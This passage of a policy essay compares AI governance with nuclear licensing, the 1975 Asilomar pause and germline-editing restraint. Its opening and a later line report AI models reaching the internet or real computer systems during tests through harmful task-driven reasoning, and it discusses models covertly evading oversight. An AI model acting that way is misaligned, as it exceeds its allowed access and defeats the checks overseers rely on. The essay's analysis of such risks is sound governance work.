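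Even a willing company can miss things. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found the fourth only while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and then widened the search to some 481 million. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. According to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a letter from Anthropic to Congress blamed the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and the company later backed away from that explanation. Investigators of the Three Mile Island accident faced much the same choice between blaming the operators and blaming the equipment that had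 misled them, and both answers were partly right.

### Putting a number on an AI failure

A reactor analyst can estimate how often a pump fails because engineers have run thousands of similar pumps. An AI model's behaviour comes from billions of weights that nobody knows how to divide into parts with separate failure rates, so the only direct way to estimate how often the model fails is to test it as a whole.

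Testing alone doesn't get very far. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean tests, which a company can easily run. But an agent that carries out ten million tasks a day would still be allowed 1,000 failures a day at that rate. To support a claim of less than one failure a year, the company would need

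3 × 10,000,000 × 365 ≈ 11 billion clean tests.

The tests would also have to resemble real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it.

Anthropic's own search shows how hard such a rate is to interpret. It found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. All three came from evaluations built by a single partner, so the rate in those evaluations must have been much higher, and the rate elsewhere may have been close to zero. The overall rate depends at least as much on how often a particular mistake exposed the models to the internet as on the models themselves.

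Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is about as close as any AI company has come to a reactor-style safety case. It makes eight claims about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and grades them in words such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight undetected. Much of the rest depends on that claim, because seeing no serious misalignment is reassuring only if the company would have detected it. A model good at hiding would weaken several of the arguments at once, just as one flood can disable both of a reactor's backup generators. Anthropic lists this possibility among the argument's limitations.

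Layers can also fail without anyone noticing. The closed valves at Three Mile Island went unnoticed for two days. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis of the company's report for security specialists, says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, one of the automatic filters in its defences against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", a change that SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) connects to the cybersecurity incidents. It is good that the rating responds to evidence, but without numbers an outsider cannot tell whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

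METR's evaluators reviewed the misalignment argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. This is like approving a reactor because it is too small to hurt many people, which is a reasonable basis for approval but would not apply to a bigger reactor.

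Nobody can give a believable failure probability for a frontier model today. This does not rule out licensing, because the United States licensed most of its present reactors before risk assessment was in regular use. Regulators relied on wide margins, backups and a list of accidents that a plant had to survive. They could do that because they knew the amount of radioactive material and heat involved, and so understood the worst case fairly well. An AI regulator could also demand margins and backups, but it would have no agreed worst accident to design them for. The strongest containment may be to limit what a model can reach, such as the internet, other companies' systems or its own weights, since engineers understand networks far better than they understand models.

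### Companies that inspect each other

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, the organisational scholar Bhardwaj argues that AI companies should regulate themselves as the nuclear industry did, because a reckless company can push its rivals into recklessness and a disaster at one would hurt them all. American utilities reasoned the same way after 1979, but they also had money at stake. Under US law, if a reactor has an accident that exceeds its own insurance, the owners of all the others must contribute, currently up to roughly $160 million per reactor. AI companies have no such shared liability, though Hatz's review includes a proposal to adapt nuclear liability law to AI.

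The utilities also had the advantage of being mostly local monopolies that did not compete for customers, so an engineer from Ohio could walk through a plant in Pennsylvania without learning anything that would hurt its owner. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) already shows the trouble this causes. METR's staff saw extensive non-public data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. That worry is legitimate, but readers still have to take METR's word for the conclusion.

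A neutral inspector is therefore more practical than inspection by rivals. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents inside the companies might go rogue (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). METR found little to object to in the redactions. The October review was more limited. It drew only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no cuts. That month, Anthropic gave METR's staff employee-level access to its systems (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, 2026).

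METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February edition, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. Anthropic's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from that summer's models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

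Critics doubt that this amounts to oversight. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, has close social ties to AI companies' staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The last objection is the most serious. The NRC also keeps inspectors permanently at each plant, but they work for the government, move on after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff, and report to an agency that can shut the plant. INPO had that agency behind it, but METR has nothing comparable, so it can embarrass a company but not stop it. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is good.

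### What the rules cost

Many supporters of nuclear power think regulators made reactors so expensive that the world burned coal instead, and that regulation could hold back AI in the same way. Costs did rise steeply. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, 2016) found that American reactors begun in the late 1960s cost as little as $600 to $900 per kilowatt, in 2010 dollars and before interest. Most American reactors still under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident cost between $3,000 and $6,000 per kilowatt.

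The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in 1990 that regulation had quadrupled the cost of a plant, on top of inflation. Regulators kept issuing new rules while plants were half built, so crews tore out finished work and redid it while interest accumulated. At 10% interest, a five-year delay adds 61% to the money already spent. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971, so building fewer plants probably led to more deaths.

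Other evidence points to causes besides regulation. A study of American plants by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) attributed more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising labour, and found that safety rules only partly explained the rising cost of containment buildings. Costs also rose in France, which had a single state utility and a steadier regulator, while Lovering and her colleagues found that they fell in South Korea. Critics of that paper replied that the Korean figures came from the industry and that leaving out interest hides the cost of delay. The two newest reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, cost about $35 billion instead of the planned $14 billion, partly because of an unfinished design and their supplier's bankruptcy. Regulation was clearly one cause of the increase, but Cohen's factor of four looks too high for the effect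 of rules alone. Changing the rules during construction probably did more damage than their strictness.

For AI, this is a good reason to settle the requirements before a company spends billions on a training run, and to be wary of open-ended standards. American reactor operators long had to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limit, and critics complained that the duty had no stopping point. In POWER Magazine's *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* (2026), the NRC's chairman defended dropping the duty, arguing that graded dose thresholds would replace vague expectations without lowering safety standards. Radiation doses can be measured, but an AI regulator would have to find something to measure before it could set an equally clear threshold.

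### What turned the public away

The other side replies that accidents did more than rules to stop nuclear power. Italians voted against it in 1987, the year after Chernobyl. Germany shut eight reactors within months of Fukushima and the last three in 2023. Japan had relied on nuclear power for more than a quarter of its electricity, but it ran no reactors for almost two years from September 2013. On this view, strict rules protected the industry, and the accidents they failed to prevent hurt it most.

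Accidents explain the decline of nuclear power well in Germany and Japan but less well in the United States. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, the years before the Three Mile Island accident, largely because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and borrowing had become expensive. Accidents and rules are not really rival explanations, since each big accident brought more rules. An AI company that wants light regulation in 2030 therefore has a strong interest in avoiding an AI disaster in 2027, including one caused by a competitor.

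Strict rules are of little use if the industry controls the regulator, a problem economists call regulatory capture. The United States opened nuclear technology to private companies in the 1950s because it feared falling behind, according to RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023). It gave one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, the job of both promoting and regulating the industry. Congress split the two roles in 1974, creating the NRC. Japan kept its regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was man-made and that collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner had helped cause it.

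The American separation is now under some strain. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* links the proposal to an executive order directing the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. An agency ordered to encourage an industry will find it harder to refuse a licence, though the old process may well have been too slow.

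Capture would be a greater danger in AI, because the companies employ most of the people who understand the models. In an article that nuclear-news reposted as *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026), the antitrust writer Matt Stoller argues that letting AI's builders decide how the public governs them is a more immediate danger than the machines. He would apply ordinary law, such as negligence and fraud, to the people in charge. A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Calvin acknowledged that the bill had good provisions, but objected that it seemed to make blocking a model extremely hard for the executive branch. Replying to Calvin, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

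Licensing can also benefit the companies it restrains by keeping out smaller competitors. NuScale, an American reactor developer, spent more than $500 million preparing a single design for NRC certification. OpenAI or Google could pay that from a few weeks' computing budget, while a university or a small developer of open-weight models could not. A high compute threshold would exempt small developers at first, but it would have to fall as algorithms improve, and they would then need licences too.

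## The 1975 Asilomar pause and later pauses in AI

Genetic engineering had no regulator to license it in 1974, when some of the biologists who had developed it asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments, and the colleagues complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could resume. People who want AI researchers to hold back have often treated the episode as a model.

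### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to know whether bacteria would take up genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can make human cells cancerous in the laboratory. He planned to use *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Microbiologists urged him to call off the experiment, and he did in early 1972, as Peterson (2010) recounts in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*.

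Few laboratories could then join DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. This became much easier in 1973, when Herbert Boyer, Stanley Cohen and others used an enzyme that cuts DNA into pieces with "sticky ends", which readily rejoin. Researchers could now splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. When Boyer described the work at a conference that June, someone remarked that "now we can put together any DNAs we want to". The participants wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee.

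The committee's letter appeared in July 1974. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, feared that altered *E. coli* might spread among people and animals with unpredictable effects. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry
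- joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself

They asked only for caution about splicing other animal DNA into bacteria, and admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". This was much less than a halt to genetic engineering, although people often remember it as one.

*Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* both report that everyone observed the pause. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so the evidence is largely the word of people in the field. Their claim is still plausible, because academic biologists work to publish, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have exposed them. Britain's Medical Research Council also helped by essentially banning the experiments listed in the letter, a year after smallpox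 from a London laboratory had killed two people. One company that sold the cutting enzymes included a notice telling customers not to use them for those experiments.

### Matching the laboratory to the risk

The participants at Asilomar included 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and four lawyers. Some scientists didn't want to call any experiment hazardous, in case the pause became permanent. Others thought governments would ban the research if scientists looked careless. Berg later recalled that the debate shifted when someone suggested grading experiments by risk and setting stricter precautions for each higher grade. Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, also suggested breeding bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

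Roger Dworkin, a law professor, frightened many of his listeners on the last evening with a talk about who would pay if an experiment hurt someone. The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote, but Brenner insisted on one, and the participants overwhelmingly backed the recommendations. Cohen and Boyer later complained that people had been afraid to disagree.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out the result:

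| Containment | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally swap genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes a spray |
| Moderate | Most work with DNA from animal viruses or mammals | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
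| High | Making an organism that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers, filtered or burned exhaust air, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |
| None adequate yet | Using DNA from highly dangerous germs, toxin genes, or more than 10 litres of a potentially harmful culture | Wait |

The scheme let people who disagreed about the danger agree on a procedure, and it was specific enough for a graduate student to follow.

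The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, turned the scheme into guidelines. A 1975 draft was so lax that 48 biologists signed a protest. NIH (1976) released the final version on 23 June, and it was stricter than the Asilomar statement. By Peterson's account, the paused work resumed only after that release, so the pause lasted nearly two years. In other accounts, it ended at the conference.

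### What gave the guidelines force

The NIH had no legal power to regulate research, but it could refuse to fund it. The guidelines applied to its own laboratories and to everyone who held its grants or contracts, and the other big federal funders soon adopted them. The NIH also planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe their containment procedures. A university biologist who ignored the rules risked losing the funding for the work and the chance to publish it.

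This system did not cover companies. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached the floor of either house, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Lobbying by scientists was part of the reason. The Food and Drug Administration did put pressure on companies by announcing that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the guidelines. Britain gave its safety regulator legal authority over both industrial and university laboratories.

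Compliance weakened once labs were racing each other. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was competing with other groups to clone an insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid.

The NIH loosened its rules as evidence came in. At a workshop in June 1977, experts agreed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a dangerous germ. In December 1978 the NIH lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted the safest ones. It then revised the guidelines about every three months. By 1983, when Talbot was writing, scientists had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated harm.

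This step is hard to repeat for AI. The laboratory strain stayed much the same from year to year, so a finding about it remained useful. AI developers replace their models every few months with more capable ones, and a good safety record for one model is only weak evidence that its successor is safe.

### How closely AI resembles the case

In *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for MIRI, Grace (2015) asked whether recombinant DNA was a fair comparison for efforts to prepare for advanced AI. She started from six features that make AI safety work look unlikely to succeed: the danger is new, few eminent scientists worry about it, predicting it takes complicated reasoning, the remedies are useless if the danger isn't real, there is little feedback along the way, and people have to act at least fifteen years in advance.

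Asilomar had several of these features. The danger was fairly new, though less so than with AI, because doctors already knew how to deal with infections. The reasoning was speculative, nobody could safely learn by trial and error, and most of the remedies, apart from better laboratory hygiene, had little other use. But many leading biologists were worried, and they had already scheduled the experiments that worried them. Grace found no sign that anyone at Asilomar was preparing for dangers fifteen years away.

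These two differences have shrunk since Grace wrote in 2015, so AI is now a closer match on her criteria. Hundreds of AI experts and executives signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and in 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into real computer systems during tests.

Conditions are now less favorable than those that helped the biologists succeed. Grace quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that agreement was easier because the field was small, and that competition and commercial pressure would make it harder today. Peterson reports a similar view among commentators, who think the approach might still work if the research is truly new, nobody yet has a commercial interest in it, and few scientists would have to stop. Frontier AI is concentrated in a few companies, which helps, but they have enormous commercial interests.

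Grace is also careful about calling Asilomar a success, because recombinant DNA turned out to be fairly safe and nobody knows whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger. She imagines organisms escaping about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. Those precautions would halve the harm from an organism that causes stomach aches, but would delay the disaster by only about a month if the organism would destroy civilisation. The weakened bacteria were also hardier than their designers believed.

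She describes how scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be, a bias that will be familiar to anyone who follows AI companies. Berg, James Watson and Maxine Singer, one of the Asilomar organisers, all noticed it. Robert Pollack, the biologist who first warned Berg's laboratory about SV40, admitted that he would probably have explained away the danger if the work had been his.

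### Who defined the problem

David Baltimore, another organiser, told the participants at the start that they would not discuss biological weapons or the wider uses of genetic engineering. That left laboratory safety, on which the participants were the experts.

Ben Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, who study science and democracy, think this was a serious mistake. They object that the scientists defined the question before the public had any say, a criticism Blue and Hogan (2024) take up in *Getting democracy wrong*. In their view, everyone should have a say in whether to develop a technology and for whose benefit, and citizens have little influence if they hear about it only after specialists have reduced it to a question of safety equipment, such as air filters and gloves. The scientists also had careers at stake. Hurlbut (2015) notes in *Limits of Responsibility* that biologists discussing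 embryo editing in Napa in 2015 even called themselves "interested stakeholders".

Berg replied that the other questions were still far off, while the experiments were about to begin, so a three-day meeting had to concentrate on whether they were dangerous. He and Baltimore both thought the meeting succeeded largely because it kept to scientific questions. Berg doubted that the same method could settle disputes over embryonic stem cells, where people disagree about values and more data will not resolve the disagreement.

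Berg is probably right that a wider agenda would have prevented agreement in three days. But agreement among scientists did not settle the matter. On the evening the NIH guidelines came out, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a public hearing on whether Harvard and MIT could do the research at all. The city appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. The members, who had known nothing about recombinant DNA, heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines and some extra restrictions.

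Aidinoff and Kaiser's *We've Been Here Before* concludes that the scientists' self-policing was a small part of a much larger process. It also points out that Cambridge's February 1977 ordinance did not drive research away, and the city became a centre of the biotechnology industry. One city's history doesn't prove that public involvement caused the boom, but it counts against the view that lay people would have shut the laboratories.

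The dispute suggests separating the question of how to contain an AI system from the question of whether to build it. Engineers could meet and agree on how to isolate a model during a hacking test, much as biologists agreed on airlocks, but they have no special authority to decide whether anyone should build superintelligence.

### The AI versions

In Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, law professor Hank Greely defines an "Asilomar" as a process in which scientists call for a pause in their own research until a meeting can sort out the issues. None of the best-known AI versions fits this definition.

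In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute invited AI researchers, executives and other experts to the same conference centre, where they agreed on 23 voluntary principles. Thousands of people later signed them. Under one principle, people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources". The biologists of 1975 had used the same word when they called for "a commensurate scale of containment", but they also listed what each level required. The AI principles included no such list and named no experiments to postpone. Many of them are vague, as Blue and Hogan point out, and this made them easy to sign. Blue and Hogan also see the exercise as a way of keeping control with the industry.

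In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months, so that they and outside experts could develop safety protocols. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk. No leading company stopped. Development seemed to speed up instead, according to Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*, and Musk started his own AI company within months.

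The 1974 letter had only eleven signatories, but Berg, Boyer and Cohen were among the few people who could do the experiments. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the 2023 letter, so most of its signatories were asking someone else to stop. The 2023 request was also harder to apply, because nobody knows how powerful a model will be until some of the training is done, whereas a biologist could tell from the materials on the bench whether the 1974 letter covered an experiment. And no public funder backed the 2023 letter, because the companies were spending their own and their investors' money.

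The blanket critique of self-regulation fits the 2023 letter poorly, because companies that wanted to keep control had little reason to welcome a call to stop work. Blue and Hogan nevertheless treat the letter as part of the same industry-friendly process.

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company would set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess them, and have a board committee review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would watch over it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

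External audits improve on the 2017 principles, but none of the reported steps requires a company to delay an experiment or training run. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The companies' own directors would receive the audits, whereas from 1978 the NIH required every university's biosafety committee to include at least two people from outside the university.

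The accord says it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time. The biologists' request was also voluntary at first, and rules tied to funding followed within two years. The accord could develop the same way if Congress acts, although Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA.

### When only one company stops

Two months later one of the signatories, Anthropic, paused on its own. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities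 research.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI timelines, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

It may seem strange that six weeks shrinks to so little, but simple arithmetic explains much of it. Suppose the whole field pauses for *d* days and then carries on as before. A dangerous capability then arrives *d* days later. If only one company pauses, and it would have been first by *g* days, the delay is

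the smaller of *d* and *g*,

because the runner-up gets there anyway. If the company would not have been first, its pause causes no delay at all. Say it has a one-in-three chance of being first, and would be three weeks ahead if it were. A six-week pause then postpones the capability by

1/3 × 21 days = 7 days

on average. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, so the pause may cost the company much less than six weeks of progress. In this example the figure falls below seven days only if the company loses less than three weeks.

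A lone pause also sets back whoever makes it more than a pause by the whole field, in which everyone keeps their place. The biologists who waited in 1974 knew that their rivals were waiting too, and that they could still study the same genes afterwards. A company that pauses alone may lose customers, staff and investors to competitors that it considers less careful, and if it falls far enough behind, it also loses influence over how they behave.

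The number of days gained is only part of a delay's benefit. Better security makes the next model's weights harder to steal, which helps even if a competitor reaches the same capability first. A delay can also influence other developers. Berg acted alone when he dropped his SV40 experiment in 1972, and his decision did not stop other laboratories. But other biologists knew about it, and Singer later described it as an important origin of the discussions that led to the 1974 letter. Anthropic's delay could have a similar effect if OpenAI and Google followed. Chinese developers would also have to join, or the pause would last only as long as the American lead.

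Voluntary restraint can also alarm a rival. Leo Szilard tried to keep fission research secret in 1939, but some of his colleagues refused to stop publishing, and he could not make them comply. Papers on fission did later become scarce in the main American physics journal. By Aidinoff and Kaiser's account, Soviet physicists took this as confirmation that fission mattered for weapons and pressed their government harder to take it seriously. A rival could suspect a breakthrough if AI companies pause without explanation, so Amodei was right to announce the delay and give his reasons.

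A government can also impose a pause on a whole field. In October 2014 the United States suspended funding for certain experiments that might make viruses more dangerous, without waiting for virologists to agree. It could do this because it was paying for the work. Frontier AI is privately funded, so to get the same result the US government would have to pass a law or restrict the supply of chips, and it would need a treaty to cover Chinese companies.

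## The restraint on human germline editing

Scientists have been able to edit the genes of human embryos for more than a decade, and a fertility clinic could use an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. Only one team is known to have done so. No international agency monitors for such pregnancies, and starting one requires no rare materials. People who want to halt some AI development cite this restraint as evidence that humanity can leave a feasible and valuable technology alone.

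### Stopping a pregnancy at the clinic

Gene-editing tools are cheap, but starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo also requires a willing patient, an embryologist and a doctor to transfer the embryo. The doctor can lose their licence, and in many countries the clinic can too, which is why most rules apply at the moment of transfer.

The legal analysis *Heritable human genome editing* explains that British law lets a clinic place only a "permitted" embryo in a woman, which rules out any embryo whose nuclear DNA has been altered. Parliament has made an exception for a treatment that replaces faulty mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy and carry a little DNA of their own. A legislature can therefore loosen the rule for one purpose and keep it for the rest.

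No US law makes heritable editing a crime. But since late 2015, Congress has attached a condition to its annual spending bills that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from accepting applications for trials of it. A trial without the FDA's permission would be illegal, so nobody can lawfully start one. The fiscal 2027 measure contains the condition again, according to FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1*.

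Congress has to renew the ban every year, which makes it fragile. In 2019 Sanford Bishop, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, left it out of his bill. He accepted its return after hearing from colleagues, as a safeguard until the committees that set policy took over, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). Those committees have still not replaced it. Another long-standing condition bars federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, but private and foreign money can pay for it.

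The only binding treaty on human germline editing is the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997. Article 13 lets doctors and scientists alter the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and forbids any attempt to make heritable changes. In 2022 the committee that oversees the treaty clarified that the article also covers research, and that nobody may use edited embryos or eggs for procreation (Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13 of the Convention*). By late 2023, 30 states had ratified the convention, but Britain, China and the United States had not. The convention has no inspectors, and national courts have to enforce it.

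Journals and colleagues can also withhold recognition. In 2015 a team in Guangzhou reported editing human embryos that could not have developed into babies. Its leader said *Nature* and *Science* had rejected the paper partly on ethical grounds, and it appeared in a less prominent journal. Meanwhile, professional bodies published much advice. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* (Brokowski, 2018) examined 61 ethics statements issued within about three years.

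### What the 2020 survey counted

Françoise Baylis, a Canadian bioethicist, and three colleagues surveyed the policies of 106 countries in 2020. They found that 96 had some relevant policy. Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, written by one of the four, gives the counts:

| Policy | Countries, for starting a pregnancy | Countries, for laboratory work only |
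|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Unclear | 3 | 6 |
| No policy on this use | 18 | 56 |

Of the 78 countries that had a policy on heritable editing, 75 (96%) prohibited it. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, argued that a global agreement "could be within reach" (*New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*).

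The agreement is impressive, but the finding that no country permits heritable editing does not mean that every country forbids it. Of the 106 countries surveyed, 28 had no policy on the practice, and the survey left out nearly half the world's countries. A clinic that wanted to avoid the rules could look among these countries. The survey also counted guidelines, not just laws. China's guidelines had prohibited heritable editing since 2003 but carried no criminal penalties, and someone there did it anyway.

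### He Jiankui's experiment

In January 2015 a small group of scientists and lawyers met in Napa, California, to discuss embryo editing. David Baltimore and Paul Berg, two of the organisers of Asilomar, were among them. The group strongly discouraged any attempt to produce a child from an edited embryo and called for a larger meeting. The American, British and Chinese academies held that meeting in Washington in December. In their closing statement, the organisers said that clinical use would be "irresponsible" until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the particular use was appropriate. They did not say who would decide whether that consensus existed.

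He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen who had trained at two American universities, led a team that recruited couples in which the man had HIV. The team used CRISPR to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. The medical case was poor because clinics could already prevent infection by washing the father's sperm. Chinese investigators later found that the team had forged an ethics certificate and had sent other men to take the fathers' blood tests, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment. Twin girls were born in October 2018 and a third child in 2019.

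The news broke on 25 November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong. The organisers had invited He Jiankui to speak without knowing about the twins, and kept the invitation open so that scientists could question the work. About 400 people attended the talk, along with nearly 100 journalists and photographers, and more than a million watched online. Baltimore, who chaired the organising committee, then told the audience there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". Baltimore and the British geneticist Robin Lovell-Badge recount this in *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, which appeared in the same volume on AI as Aidinoff and Kaiser's essay.

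The organisers did not know, but several other scientists did. Michael Deem of Rice University, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate, told the Associated Press that he was present when some of the couples gave their consent. Stephen Quake, a former supervisor at Stanford, heard about the plan and later about the pregnancy. Quake had urged He Jiankui to get ethical approval, and Stanford cleared Quake of misconduct. Matthew Porteus, also at Stanford, heard about the plan in early 2018 and objected. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, received an email about the pregnancy that April and replied that he disapproved, but he stayed on as an adviser to He Jiankui's company for months. None of them spoke out publicly. Some may have felt bound by confidentiality, and no organisation was responsible for receiving such reports.

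In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for illegal medical practice. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China then amended its criminal code to make implanting edited embryos a crime. BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* calls this a retrospective justification for the jailing, though the court had already convicted him of an existing offence.

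The system for detecting violations did not catch He Jiankui. A journalist found his trial in a public registry where his team had entered it, and he had hired a publicist and recorded videos to announce the births. Someone who wanted to keep such a trial secret might have succeeded, because an edited child looks like any other, and proving the edit would require DNA from the child and preferably from both parents. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge concede that scientists lack "the capacity for global monitoring". They know of no further attempts, but nobody has looked systematically.

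Secret germline editing is less worrying than it sounds, because secrecy removes most of the reward. A scientist who wants fame has to publish, and a clinic that wants customers has to advertise. The people most likely to edit without being caught are those with a private reason to do it, such as a rich couple and a discreet doctor.

He Jiankui seems to have expected praise in 2018, so the prospect of punishment did not deter him. His team published its own ethical principles for embryo editing that week, in a journal that later retracted them. His prison sentence probably changed what others expect. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness. The Russian health ministry called clinical use premature, and no birth is known to have followed. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge themselves are rightly "reluctant to credit the summit statements"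 for the restraint since then. The prison sentence is a more likely cause, and the lack of a good medical reason to edit embryos is even more likely. The sentence did not end He Jiankui's career, since he returned to gene-editing research after leaving prison in 2022.

### A moratorium or a pathway

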